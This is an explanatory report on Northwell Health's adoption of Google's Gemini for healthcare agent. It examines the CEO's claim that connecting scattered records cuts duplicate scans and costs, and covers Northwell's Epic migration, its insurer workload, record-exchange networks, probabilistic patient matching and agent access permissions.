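# Northwell Health's use of Google's Gemini for healthcare to connect scattered patient records

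## What Northwell and Google announced in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Google Cloud named Northwell Health among the launch customers of Gemini for healthcare, an AI product for hospitals and health insurers. Northwell, a not-for-profit group of hospitals and clinics based in New Hyde Park, on Long Island, is the largest health system in New York. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *John D’Angelo, MD*, it has 28 hospitals and more than 1,000 outpatient facilities in New York and Connecticut, over 20,000 physicians, 104,000 employees and an operating budget above $22 billion. In an interview with *Fortune*, which Gioino reported in *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* (2026), Northwell's chief executive, John D'Angelo, argued that scattered patient records lead doctors to repeat work and waste money. Google says its product can connect those records. This would lower medical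 bills only if the software finds the right records, clinicians trust what it finds and act differently because of it, and the savings reach whoever pays.

Northwell Health announced in October 2025 that D'Angelo, an emergency physician by training, had succeeded Michael Dowling, who had run the system for 23 years. D'Angelo had by then spent more than 25 years there, starting as an emergency doctor at Glen Cove. He later oversaw the performance of all of Northwell's emergency departments, according to LEADERS's *Vision, Values, And Execution*. He was speaking about the emergency room as someone who had worked in one and managed many, but also as the head of a customer on the day of a product launch. His interest in the subject predates the product. Southwick (2025), in *Northwell Health’s new CEO outlines top priorities*, interviewed him on his first day in the job, and they discussed the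 system's digital transformation and its recent merger with Nuvance Health.

### The product and its first customers

Gemini for healthcare is an AI agent, a system that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with other software. It draws on a hospital's or insurer's existing record, billing and insurance systems to do tasks such as summarizing a patient's chart or preparing paperwork for an insurer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google’s Gemini for healthcare puts focus ‘back on human health’* that it reads patient records but does not write to them, so for now a doctor or nurse still makes any change.

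Google built Gemini for healthcare on its general Gemini agent for office work, which it had introduced a month earlier. It already sold versions for government, financial services and legal work. Hughes (2026), in *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*, called Google the latest big technology company to launch an agent platform specifically for health care.

Of the seven launch customers, Northwell, HCA Healthcare and Hartford HealthCare run hospitals, and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts is an insurer. Highmark Health owns both an insurer and the Allegheny Health Network hospitals. Optum is the health-services arm of UnitedHealth Group, whose other main business is health insurance. The seventh customer is Stanford School of Medicine. Google is thus selling to both hospitals and insurers, which spend a good deal of effort disputing payment with each other. According to HelenTech's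 *Google Cloud、医療向け AI「Gemini for healthcare」を発表。米国でプレビュー版を提供開始* (2026), a Japanese account of the launch, hospital staff can have the agent assemble a request to an insurer or draft an appeal, and the insurer's staff can have it compare incoming requests with the company's medical policies for a human reviewer.

The product is available only in the United States and only in preview, which means customers can try it before Google declares it finished, and its features may still change. *Google Cloud launches Gemini for Healthcare in preview* (Daws, 2026) described it as open to customers of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for organizations. Constantin reported that customers pay either per user or by usage. The agent can read records in software from two large suppliers, Epic and Oracle Health, and Google expects to add NextGen Healthcare in the coming months.

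The label "launch customer" does not show how many of Northwell's 20,000 physicians have the agent, in which hospitals, or for which tasks. Pennic (2026) wrote in *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare as an Enterprise Agentic Orchestration Layer* that Google developed the product with medical centers, health plans and health system operators, so some customers probably had experience with it before November. Northwell and Google had already announced a collaboration in 2022 that, Hospital Management reported, included summaries of medical information.

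### Where the records are

An electronic health record, or EHR, is the software in which a hospital or medical practice keeps its patients' charts, which include diagnoses, medicines, allergies, test results and doctors' notes. Each organization chooses its own software and keeps charts of the care it gave, so a patient has a separate record at each one. The United States has no national chart that combines them.

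A woman with recurring abdominal pain might see a family doctor, who sends her to an independent imaging center for a scan. Months later, while she is visiting relatives, a hospital there scans her again. She now has charts in three places. Two of them may well use Epic, but her charts are still separate because each organization runs its own copy of the software with its own database. Her insurer holds the claims, which are the bills that the three organizations sent, and these may be the only place where all her visits appear together. But a claim shows that a scan took place and what the provider charged for it, not what the radiologist saw, which is in the chart.

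Organizations send each other scattered records through networks built for the purpose, so a doctor in the next emergency room might be able to call up some of this woman's history. The practical questions are how much of it the doctor could get, how quickly, and whether a busy doctor would look.

### How hospitals get paid

Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays for each test, visit or procedure, so a hospital earns more when it does more. The needless second scan D'Angelo complains about is a waste for the insurer and for a patient who pays part of the bill, but it may be income for the hospital that performed it. Under other contracts, the insurer pays a fixed sum for a patient's care, so the hospital bears the cost of the extra scan and gains by avoiding it.

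One way insurers hold down the number of services they pay for is prior authorization, an approval that the doctor must obtain before some treatments or tests. The doctor's office sends the insurer a request with notes from the patient's chart, and the insurer compares these with its criteria for covering the service. The No Surprises Act, a federal law in force since 2022, bars most private health plans from requiring prior authorization for emergency care.

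A denial is an insurer's refusal to approve or pay for care. The insurer can deny a request for prior authorization before the patient receives care, or deny the claim after the hospital has provided it. The insurer may judge that the patient did not need the service, or it may find a document missing. The hospital or the patient can then appeal, asking the insurer to reverse its decision, usually with more evidence from the chart.

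### D'Angelo's argument

D'Angelo illustrated his case to Gioino with an example from his own time in the emergency room. When a patient he did not know arrived, he would treat that person "de novo", as if there were no medical history, although he knew that the information was "out there somewhere". He could try to find it, or he could make assumptions, which might mean ordering a CT scan (computed tomography, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays) without knowing whether the patient had already had four for the same condition.

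Set out as a chain, the argument has four claims:

1. Information about a patient lies scattered among organizations.
2. An emergency doctor who does not have it treats the patient as new.
3. That doctor orders a CT scan which the patient may already have had, perhaps several times.
4. Scans of this kind, along with other unneeded care, push up costs.

Hardly anyone disputes that the information is scattered. Kurian (2026), the head of Google Cloud, says so in *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, and his colleague Aashima Gupta told Gioino that people in hospitals now act as the "integration layer" between systems. Both are selling a remedy, but cases like the woman with three charts were already familiar.

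The claim that emergency doctors start from nothing is harder to assess. D'Angelo was describing his own practice, and he has since spent years in management. How well the description fits a Northwell emergency room in 2026 depends on which outside records its doctors can now open and how much time they have to read them. Even when the records are available, a doctor with a very sick patient may decide that piecing them together would take too long, and an agent would then be useful for its speed.

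Gioino describes the scan as something that could happen, and the figure of four earlier scans is an illustration rather than an average. Even an exact figure would not prove waste, because a doctor who has seen the first four scans may have excellent reasons to order a fifth. A kidney stone can move, for example, and bleeding in the brain can spread. D'Angelo's case depends on avoidable repeat scans, which a clinician would not have ordered after seeing an earlier one. Nobody can identify these scans from billing records alone, because a bill does not show what the doctor would have done if they had seen the earlier scan.

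D'Angelo linked duplicate scans to costs cautiously, saying that in his view fragmentation was to blame for "some of the costs that have gotten away from us". Gioino's article places the remark next to figures for rising insurance premiums, which makes the link look stronger than D'Angelo claimed. Many things raise premiums, and the CT example doesn't show how much of the rise comes from duplicate tests.

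The argument also assumes, as D'Angelo's example does, that a doctor who sees the earlier scan will decide against a new one. If doctors order the new scan anyway, connecting Northwell's records would leave them better informed, which is valuable, but it wouldn't reduce the number of scans or the bill.

### Three possible savings

The CT example concerns savings on scans, but the interview also implies that clinicians would spend less time searching for information and that Northwell would need less labor to deal with insurers. The evidence for each saving is different, and a good result for one would be little evidence for the others.

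D'Angelo's recollection describes a plausible mechanism for an effect on repeat scans, but it isn't evidence of how large the effect is. Measuring that would require comparing how often doctors order repeat scans with and without access to a patient's outside records.

He said that for every 10 minutes a doctor spends with a patient, the doctor spends 20 on the computer. But those 20 minutes include documenting the visit as well as looking up old data and tracking things down, and connecting records automatically would reduce only the time spent searching. In Google's announcement, Kurian writes that clinicians spend nearly 28 hours a week manually reconciling information, and Pennic repeats this. HelenTech traces the figure to a survey by Google Cloud and the polling firm Harris Poll, but describes it as time spent on clinical documentation and administrative work, a far broader category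 that includes a lot of typing unrelated to another hospital's records. The 28 hours are therefore better read as an upper limit on the time that connecting records could save than as an estimate of it. Saving time also saves money only if the hospital sees more patients in the same hours or pays for fewer hours. If doctors use the time to talk to their patients for longer, which is the main hope in Gioino's article, patients benefit but the hospital's costs stay the same.

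The work of dealing with insurers is easier to count, because many people do it full time. D'Angelo said about 400 Northwell employees do nothing but contest denials. According to American Medical Association figures cited by Gioino, each US physician completes about 40 prior authorizations a week, which take around 13 hours of physician and staff time (roughly 20 minutes per request), and 40% of practices employ people who work only on prior authorizations. The association represents physicians and is a party to the dispute with insurers, but clinicians do seem to feel the burden keenly. Karen Hanlon, the president of Highmark Health, said that when her company asked its clinicians what it should fix after prior authorization, they told it to keep working on prior authorization.

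Gioino also cites the American Hospital Association's estimate that administration makes up 25% to 35% of US health spending. That figure is of little use here because it covers every kind of administrative cost, and Northwell's spending on requests and appeals is a small part of that. Scattered records are only one reason for the work on requests and appeals. An insurer may refuse a request because the report that would support it is in another hospital's system, and an agent that finds the report could help. Finding records would not help if the insurer already has the whole chart but reads its own criteria more strictly than the doctor does.

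## What Northwell already had and what it plans to add

Northwell had been a Google customer for more than four years when Google named it as a launch customer. On July 13, 2022, the two organizations announced that Northwell would make Google Cloud its preferred cloud platform, meaning its first choice when it rents computing power and storage. Google Cloud (2022) described five things that Northwell would gain:

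- a data platform that would join information from different records and recommend actions to nurses and doctors
- summaries of medical information
- automated dealings with insurers
- better digital scheduling
- predictions of which patients were at risk and how much capacity Northwell would need

The announcement gave no dates or targets for these, and the partners did not disclose the financial terms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Northwell Health inks deal with Google for cloud, AI technologies*. Two other launch customers signed with Google Cloud before Northwell did, Highmark Health in 2020 and HCA Healthcare in 2021. At least three of the seven launch customers were therefore already Google Cloud clients, so Northwell's place on the list is weak evidence that it compared several healthcare agents and preferred Google's.

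Google had also piloted a similar search tool with Ascension, its first health system partner, which pulled patients' electronic records into one screen for clinicians. News of the data sharing behind it drew heavy criticism in 2019 and scrutiny from regulators and lawmakers. Google kept the tool, named it Care Studio and signed up Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center as a second large user.

### What came of the 2022 promises

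Northwell does not appear to have published results for any of the five. Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, was the first health system to use a Gemini-based agent to summarize clinical notes, according to This Week Health's *AI Revolutionizes Healthcare*, which condenses a Google Cloud announcement of October 2025. If that is right, Northwell had no such agent in use when Hackensack Meridian started, although it may have been testing other software. Hackensack Meridian's own numbers were modest, at more than 17,000 summaries since June 2025 and over 7,000 clinicians who had benefited, or roughly two and a half summaries per clinician in about four months.

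The table sets the 2022 promises beside the tasks that Gioino lists for Gemini for healthcare.

| Promise in July 2022 | Closest task in 2026 | Northwell's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data platform joining different records | Fetches records from Epic and other systems | Moving its own records to Epic; no public account of the Google platform |
| Summaries of medical information | Writes one summary per patient and cites a source for each finding | No published results |
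| Automated dealings with insurers | Prepares and reviews prior authorizations, checks coverage | About 400 employees contest denials |
| Digital scheduling | None listed | Expects improvement from Epic |
| Predictions of risk and capacity | None listed | Hopes for risk predictions with Epic |

Northwell now looks to Epic for some of what it had planned to get from Google. *Inside Northwell's $1.2B plan to unify 30+ EHRs with Epic*, from Becker's Hospital Review, lists easier appointment scheduling among the benefits for patients. In *Using technology to elevate patient care and physician well-being* (Mirel, 2025), Deborah Mensch, Northwell's chief medical information officer, said the new EHR also opened opportunities for predictive models, such as identifying which of 10 patients with the same diagnosis might need admission.

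It is harder to tell how much automation has helped Northwell's work with insurers. Northwell still has 400 people contesting denials, so whatever it automated after 2022 left a great deal of labor. But nobody has published how many people did this work in 2022, and Northwell has grown a lot since then, so the department could have become more efficient and still have 400 people.

As described, the 2022 data platform was more ambitious than the summaries Google now sells. It was meant to work out how information from different records was related and to support "the right actions at the right time". Gemini for healthcare can flag gaps and conflicts between records and search medical guidelines, but the doctor or nurse makes the decision.

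### Northwell's own record systems

In March 2023, eight months after the Google agreement, Northwell announced that it would replace its EHRs with Epic to create one patient record across every Northwell site. The first sites were to switch in 2025, according to Northwell Health's *Northwell selects Epic to deliver next-generation electronic health record*. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Northwell earmarks $1B for Epic switch*, Joe Moscola, an executive vice president, put the cost at $1.2 billion and explained the choice by saying, "We didn't want a patchwork solution."

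Northwell had operating income of $248 million in 2025 on revenue of $20 billion, a margin of 1.2%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Northwell posts 1.2% operating margin in 2025*. At that rate, the Epic project costs nearly five years of operating income. When D'Angelo took over in October 2025, Northwell named Epic as the main part of the digital work he would advance.

Northwell had been using Sunrise, an EHR from Allscripts, and dozens of other systems. Becker's Hospital Review reported more than 30, while Mirel puts the number of primary EHRs at more than two dozen. Shortly before the Nuvance merger in 2025, Northwell's hospitals already shared a common medical record, but its outpatient practices used many different systems. Nancy Beran, the chief quality officer for outpatient care, said that about 5,000 physicians and at least 1,500 other advanced clinicians worked across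 the 30-odd systems. Northwell's outpatient care has also been growing, and hospitals' share of its business fell from 49% in 2021 to about 46%.

Northwell first tried to connect these systems without replacing them. It built its own health information exchange, a network for sharing records, so staff using one EHR could see records in another. "But it was still very clunky," Mensch told Mirel. Doctors kept complaining about the EHR in annual satisfaction surveys, including about the lack of continuity between hospital and outpatient care. Northwell's leaders eventually decided the arrangement was too costly to maintain.

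Northwell's 11 outpatient pharmacies moved to Epic, a shared record system, in November 2025. Before then, a prescription filled at one pharmacy was not always visible at another. Pharmacists can now read the same patient records as doctors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic is reshaping Northwell's pharmacy operations*. The source for this was the chief executive of the pharmacy business, who gave no measurements.

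Northwell is switching to Epic in waves. Becker's Hospital Review's *9 Epic updates in 30 days*, from February 2026, reported that Northwell had completed its first major launch in late 2025 and planned the next for May 30, 2026, in its Central Region on Long Island. The Long Island launch was to put 40,000 users on Epic at once, in operations with more than $8 billion in revenue, about two-fifths of Northwell's 2025 total. No public confirmation has turned up that it happened on that date. In spring 2025, chief financial officer Michele Cusack expected the launches to continue for two more years, into 2027.

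Large systems often split the work into waves like this. UPMC, a Pittsburgh system with 40 hospitals, decided that a single launch was too risky because its sites worked so differently from each other, its chief information officer said in Becker's Hospital Review's *'Rip the Band-Aid off'*. During a launch in waves, old and new software run side by side for a long time. When D'Angelo spoke to *Fortune* in November 2026, the software a Northwell emergency doctor used probably depended on the hospital.

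Altera Digital Health, which now owns Sunrise, told New York State that it would lay off 133 workers in Melville, Long Island, from December 31, 2026 because of a "contract expiration". Ocasio (2026), in *133 workers to lose jobs at Long Island health IT company*, mentioned Northwell's move to Epic alongside the layoffs, but Altera has not identified the client, so the two may be unrelated. Fred Pennic (2023) reported in *Northwell to Deploy Epic Enterprise EHR Platform Across System* that Northwell had extended its Sunrise contract through 2027. The layoffs are therefore poor evidence that Northwell has stopped using Sunrise.

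### What the Nuvance merger added

Northwell had 21 hospitals, 850 outpatient facilities and 80,000 employees when it signed with Google in 2022. On May 7, 2025, it completed its merger with Nuvance Health, a system based in Danbury, Connecticut, with about $3 billion in annual revenue. The merger brought Northwell to 28 hospitals. Northwell Health's *We are Northwell* (2026) lists Danbury Hospital and Vassar Brothers Medical Center among the system's seven tertiary hospitals, which provide the most specialized care.

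When Northwell merged with Nuvance in May 2025, it gained ownership of patient records at sites such as Danbury Hospital, but its doctors on Long Island could not see any more of those records than before. Giving them access requires shared software or a link between the systems. Becker's Hospital Review expected Epic to cover the combined organization within two to three years of the merger, so the former Nuvance sites may not all be on the same record until 2027 or 2028. If Northwell buys or merges with other systems, it will face the same problem each time.

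### Inside Northwell and outside it

Epic can bring together only the records that Northwell owns. If a chart belongs to another hospital or an independent imaging center, Northwell has to request it through an exchange network or some other channel. This is fairly easy when the other organization also uses Epic.

Suppose the woman with abdominal pain from the earlier example has a Northwell family doctor and goes to a Northwell emergency room. Before the move to Epic, the emergency doctor might have struggled to see the family doctor's notes because the practice and the hospital used different software. Once both are on Epic, the notes are in the same chart. But the scan from the independent imaging center and the one from the hospital near her relatives are still stored elsewhere, and the doctor would need to see both to decide whether she needs another.

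D'Angelo's four earlier CT scans can be sorted in the same way. If other Northwell hospitals did them, an emergency doctor could probably have found them by 2025 in the hospitals' shared record, at least outside the former Nuvance sites. If Northwell's outpatient centers did them, Epic should make them visible as each site switches over. Gemini for healthcare would add most if the scans came from other organizations, provided Northwell can access those records. Nobody has published a breakdown of where the missing scans are, so it's impossible to say how much of D'Angelo's complaint the $1.2 billion project will already have dealt with.

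Northwell staff expect Epic to reduce repeat testing. Mensch told Mirel that "we can avoid unnecessary lab tests if we can see what's already been done". D'Angelo made the same argument about Google's product and CT scans. If repeat tests at Northwell fall in 2027, both products could plausibly have contributed.

### What Northwell has said about Gemini for healthcare

Very little is known so far about how Northwell will use the agent. It is reasonable to guess that Northwell will try it on some of the problems D'Angelo described, but he did not tell Gioino that it would, or where it would start.

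Press coverage of the agent's uses mostly repeats Google's general description of the product. Gioino's list of tasks, which also includes estimating what a patient will owe, covers what any customer could do with the agent. Kurian's description of it as a layer that "coordinates work across the systems they already run" applies equally to Highmark or Stanford.

Northwell does not seem to have made public which tasks it will start with, which hospitals or practices will take part, how many people will use the agent, or when. It also has not given a target, such as a percentage fall in repeat CT scans or in hours spent on appeals. It may well have all of these in an internal plan, and it has good reasons to keep them private in the first month of a preview. But outsiders cannot judge whether the agent did what Northwell bought it for until Northwell publishes a target and a starting figure.

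Mensch told Mirel that a health system should identify the problem before choosing a tool, and should use data to work out how it will measure the effects on patients and doctors. She also said that AI was still in its "shiny penny phase", and expected to know within a year or two which tools were worth having. In February 2026, Google announced a nationwide randomized study of conversational AI with Included Health, a telemedicine company, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI*. Neither Google nor Northwell has announced a similar study of Gemini for healthcare.

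Northwell has been more specific about another AI tool, Abridge, which listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note. In October 2025 Northwell said it would introduce the software across all 28 hospitals. Abridge (2025) said that use of the software would grow as the Epic rollout progressed. The two tools mostly do different jobs, since Abridge writes the record of the current visit and Google's agent reads the records of past ones. But both could reduce the time at the computer that D'Angelo complained about, so if Abridge already handles much of the typing, there is less time for Google's agent to save.

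### AI from the EHR supplier, from a rival or on top of everything

In 2026, a health system that wants AI to read its charts can use what its EHR supplier builds in, buy an agent from another company, or add a layer such as Google's on top of all its systems. Northwell is already doing some of each, and mostly has to choose which tool to use for each job.

Epic has been adding AI quickly. In December 2025 it told Becker's Hospital Review that it would put AI directly into clinical, administrative and patient-facing work during 2026, according to the publication's *14 Epic updates in 30 days*. On February 4 it released AI Charting, which listens to visits and drafts notes and suggested orders. By July, Mount Sinai Medical Center had become the first health system in Florida to give its hospital nurses a similar Epic tool, according to Fred Pennic (2026), in *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends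 Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*. With built-in AI, a doctor does not have to open a second program, and a draft can go straight into the chart, whereas Google's agent is read-only. The hospital also avoids giving another company access to its records. However, a Northwell site has to be on Epic before its staff can use these tools.

Other companies offer agents for particular jobs. Amazon released Connect Health in March 2026, with functions such as checking callers' identities and managing appointments. The American Hospital Association reported that one health system moved 630 staff hours a week, equivalent to about 16 full-time employees, from identity checks to helping patients directly. Microsoft is working with Mayo Clinic on a medical AI model that other hospitals could use through Microsoft's cloud. Buying separate products lets a hospital choose the best one for each job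 and drop one that works poorly without changing the others. But each product needs its own contract, security review and link to the EHR, and the products' functions soon overlap. Northwell chose Abridge for drafting notes less than four months before Epic released its own tool for the same job. Abridge is also exploring prior authorization, one of the main jobs Google intends its agent to do.

The argument for a layer on top is that no single system holds everything a task requires. To ask an insurer to approve a scan, someone needs the patient's chart, the details of the insurance plan and the insurer's criteria, and only the chart naturally belongs in Epic. A layer should also suit an organization that is partway through changing its software or has just merged with another, because in principle it can read from all the systems involved. Northwell is in both situations. Because it already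 uses Google's cloud, it may also have less technical work to do than a hospital starting from nothing.

The agent can read only the systems it has connectors for. Northwell's hospitals will presumably keep using Sunrise until they switch to Epic, but Google has not named Sunrise among those systems. Northwell's practices have also used dozens of other systems. If Northwell has copied its scattered records onto the data platform promised in 2022, the agent might be able to read them there without a connector to every old EHR. Perhaps the most useful thing Northwell could disclose about the earlier agreement is whether it did this.

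Northwell's own exchange was also a layer on top of separate systems, and doctors disliked the result enough that Northwell chose to replace those systems. Google's agent can do much more than that exchange did, since it can read free text and write a summary instead of leaving the doctor to look through another hospital's files. But it still depends on the same kind of links between systems, and a slow or incomplete link would give it less to summarize.

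Northwell's reasons for using the agent will therefore change as the Epic project advances. In late 2026, when some sites will still be waiting to switch, the agent could help connect Northwell's own records if it can access the old software. By about 2028, Epic should have made most of that work unnecessary, and Northwell's remaining reasons to pay Google would be the agent's work with insurers and with records held by other organizations.

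## Finding a patient's records and getting permission to read them

Suppose the woman with abdominal pain comes to a Northwell emergency room on Long Island, a month after the hospital near her relatives gave her a CT scan. Several things have to go right before the Northwell doctor can use that scan:

1. A registration clerk establishes who she is.
2. Northwell's software finds out which other organizations have records about her.
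3. The software asks those organizations what they have and requests the documents that look useful.
4. The documents arrive and appear somewhere the doctor will look.
5. Someone obtains the pictures from the scan, which usually travel separately from the radiologist's written report.

An AI agent is most useful after the fourth step, when it has records to read. If the second step fails, the agent can still write an accurate summary of a chart that is missing a scan, which leaves the doctor in the same position as D'Angelo.

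Asking the patient is often the quickest way to find a record. She may remember which hospital has it, and may even have it in the hospital's app on her phone. But emergency departments also treat people who are unconscious, confused or in too much pain to remember, and doctors depend on the software to find those patients' records.

### Deciding whether two records belong to the same person

Northwell cannot look up a patient by a national health number, because the United States doesn't have one. Since the late 1990s, Congress has barred the federal health department from spending money to adopt one. Patient matching, which means deciding whether records in different systems belong to the same person, therefore relies on names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers. Names, addresses and phone numbers can change, and clerks can mistype any of these details.

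Many matching programs use a method that two statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, published in 1969. It compares two records field by field and needs two numbers for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and give nicknames.
- u is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people.

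The program multiplies the odds of a match by m/u if a field agrees and by (1 − m)/(1 − u) if it disagrees.

In an invented example, the woman is one of about a million patients at the other hospital, so before any comparison, the odds that a particular record is hers are about one in a million. The program finds a record with her surname, first name and birth date, but a different ZIP code, because the clerk there took down her relatives' address.

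| Field | m | u | Agrees? | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | Yes | 95 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.005 | Yes | 180 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.0005 | Yes | 1,900 |
| ZIP code | 0.80 | 0.02 | No | 0.204 |

The four numbers in the last column multiply to about 6.6 million. Multiplying the starting odds of one in a million by this gives odds of about 6.6 to 1, or a probability of about 87%.

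Counting the expected matches gives the same answer. Among a million strangers, about 0.025 on average would share her surname, first name and birth date but have a different ZIP code. Her own record would show that pattern about 16% of the time, and 0.16 is about 6.6 times 0.025.

The relatives' address greatly lowered the odds. If the ZIP codes had agreed, they would have multiplied the odds by 40 instead, and the result would have been about 1,300 to 1, or 99.9%. A phone number could make up for the loss, so it is worth asking for one even if many of the numbers on file are out of date. Suppose m for phone numbers is only 0.60, because people change them, and u is 0.0001. A matching number would raise the odds from 6.6 to 1 (87%) to about 40,000 to 1, while a different number would lower the probability only to 73%.

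Whether 87% is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. After a false match, the doctor reads a stranger's records, which might show a normal scan when the patient's own showed an abscess, or might not list her allergy to a drug that could kill her. The stranger also loses some privacy, and if someone files the documents in the patient's chart, the next doctor may repeat the mistake. After a missed match, the doctor sees no earlier scan and may order another, or may not learn about a serious finding from last month. With 6.6 correct matches for every false one, sending the record makes sense only if a false match does less than 6.6 times as much harm as a correct match does good.

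Fellegi and Sunter set two cut-offs. The program links pairs of records that score above the upper one, keeps apart those that score below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to check. A records department can check them the next morning, but an emergency doctor at two in the morning can't wait that long. A system that has to answer at once will usually reject doubtful pairs to avoid false matches, so it also misses some true ones. If it required 99.9% certainty, for example, it would not release this woman's scan.

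The calculation also assumes that chance agreements in different fields are independent, but in families they are not. Suppose the woman has a twin sister who lives in the same ZIP code. The sister's record agrees on surname, birth date and ZIP code and disagrees only on first name. With the numbers above, the program would give a 42% chance that the sister's record belongs to the woman, when the true chance is zero. Common names cause a smaller error. If the woman's surname were twice as common as the table assumes, the 87% would fall to about 77%, so better programs use a separate u for each name.

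Northwell could have the same problem inside its own software if a doctor asks an agent for a patient by name. In its guidelines for outside developers, Epic asks that apps with a patient search collect enough information from the user. It is probably safest for the doctor to start the agent from a chart that is already open, since the clerk has identified the patient by then.

### Four routes to the other hospital

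Records are easiest to get from a hospital that also uses Epic, because Epic's customers can exchange them through the software itself. The Northwell sites that have already switched to Epic can do this. Epic's technical documentation for a national network called the eHealth Exchange lists the main requests as patient discovery, document list query and document retrieval. In patient discovery, the doctor's system sends the woman's details and the other hospital's system looks for a match. The document list then shows what that hospital has, and the doctor's system retrieves the documents needed. Exchange between two Epic hospitals works in much the same way, with fewer technical differences to overcome.

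If the other hospital uses different software, Northwell may be able to reach it through the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a federally backed agreement that connects existing networks. The federal office for health information technology, ASTP/ONC, approves certain large networks, which link directly to one another and connect their own members, according to its *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access*. A hospital on one network can therefore ask a hospital on another for records without a separate contract. Epic runs one of the approved networks, Epic Nexus. More than 1,000 health systems and hospitals had joined TEFCA through it when Becker's Hospital Review published *Epic connects 18 organizations to federal health data network*.

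ONC's June 2026 press release, *HHS Expands Secure Access to Health Records Through the TEFCA Network*, reports that the number of records exchanged through TEFCA grew from 10 million to more than 1 billion in less than a year. Paubox's *HHS adds oversight contractor after litigation over patient record misuse* dates the 10 million to January 2025, which would make the period about 17 months. Either way, hospitals now use the network heavily. But the total counts records exchanged, and a hospital's software can request many that no doctor ever opens. It also leaves out searches that found nothing, which are the ones that matter for D'Angelo's argument.

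A request can also go unanswered. In February, ASTP/ONC (2026) presented a plan to let every provider covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, compel a response when it needs records for treatment. Some providers presumably could not do so at the time. A large hospital system such as Northwell probably has less trouble than most, but it can only get answers from organizations that have joined, and joining is voluntary. The independent imaging center that did the woman's first scan may not have joined.

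Automatic replies also depend on trust, because the hospital sending the records has no practical way to check that the requester is treating the patient. Paubox reported that after litigation over misuse of patient records, ONC hired a contractor to verify that TEFCA's members follow its rules. The contract is worth $1.28 million in its first year and up to $5.5 million through June 2031.

New York's exchange network is the Statewide Health Information Network for New York, or SHIN-NY. It consists of regional networks such as Healthix, which covers New York City and Long Island, and Hixny, based in the Albany area. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Participation of health care facilities* gave general hospitals with federally certified EHRs one year from the rule's start to join, so Northwell's New York hospitals should all be members by now. The rule doesn't cover the Connecticut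 hospitals that came with Nuvance. Connecticut has a separate state exchange, Connie.

Healthix collects records from its members and combines them, so a doctor can search one place instead of sending requests to many. This could help doctors find records from small practices and imaging centers on Long Island that use neither Epic nor TEFCA, if those providers contribute their data. It would help less with records from the hospital near the woman's relatives if that hospital is in another state.

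The fourth route is a direct request using Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). This standard divides a chart into small pieces with a fixed format, such as a patient, an allergy or a diagnostic report, so software can request only the pieces it needs. To find last month's scan, a program would send the woman's name and birth date and receive the hospital's identifier for her. It would then request the diagnostic reports filed under that identifier since the start of that month. This is much simpler than searching through a long document. Epic's *By Interface Type* lists dozens of these pieces, as well as a FHIR function for sending an insurer the documents that support a prior authorization.

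Even when hospitals use a common format, an outside organization needs permission to read their records. The setup guide for Query Connector, a program that public health agencies use to request records, says the agency must first register the program with Epic. Each hospital then has to grant the program access to its own FHIR interface, and the agency has to enter the hospital's details. Northwell would presumably need similar arrangements with every hospital it wanted to request records from directly, and it could not make them while a patient was waiting. For a hospital that Northwell has never dealt with, the exchange networks are more practical, because their members have agreed to the terms in advance.

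### The scan as well as the report

All four routes carry text well. The radiologist's report is usually a page or two, and if it arrives, the doctor learns what the scan found. The scan itself can consist of hundreds of cross-sectional images or more. Hospitals keep these in a separate imaging archive, and sending them to another hospital usually requires an image-sharing service that both hospitals use. Without one, the patient may have to bring the images on a disc.

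If the report describes a small kidney stone and the pain is the same as before, the doctor may not need to see the images. But a surgeon who wants to know whether an abscess has grown will want to see the old and new images side by side, and a radiologist reading a new scan will usually want the old one for comparison.

Accounts of Gemini for healthcare describe it reading records and citing sources, but do not mention it fetching scans from another hospital's archive. ChatGPT has a comparable link to Epic. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* lists clinical notes, medications, conditions, visits and laboratory results among the things a clinician can review with it, but not images. An agent of this kind could therefore tell the doctor that the woman had a CT scan last month and quote the report, but staff would still have to get the images.

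### What Google's connectors can reach

A connector is a link that lets the agent fetch information from another system, such as Epic or a claims system, without the hospital first copying its records into a new database. According to Pennic, the connectors inherit the permissions each user has in the source system. If a Northwell nurse cannot open a psychiatric record in Epic, the agent should not be able to open it for that nurse either.

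Google has not published all the technical details, but Microsoft describes how its own healthcare agent software can get access to records. The clinician signs in with an EHR account, and the EHR issues a token, a temporary digital pass that the software sends with each FHIR request. The token can cover one patient or every patient the clinician may view. OpenAI's plugin has similar limits and cannot override a chart's permissions. Such products normally inherit the user's permissions, so this feature gives Northwell little reason to prefer Google's.

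Access permissions don't make every use of the agent appropriate. Hospitals usually let emergency staff open far more charts than they need, because nobody can predict which patients will arrive, and rely on audits to catch people who look up a neighbor. An agent with the same permissions could go through hundreds of charts in the time a person takes to read one. Northwell would need logs of which charts the agent opened, for whom and for what task.

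D'Angelo's example depends on whether the connectors reach records that belong to other organizations. Most of the evidence suggests they do not do so directly. Hughes describes the product as connecting to a healthcare organization's own EHR, claims workflows and other systems, and Kurian's announcement refers to the systems customers already run. Gioino reports that it draws on "Epic and other systems", which could mean other systems within the same hospital. HelenTech, however, lists outside records alongside the EHR as sources for the agent's summary of a patient's history.

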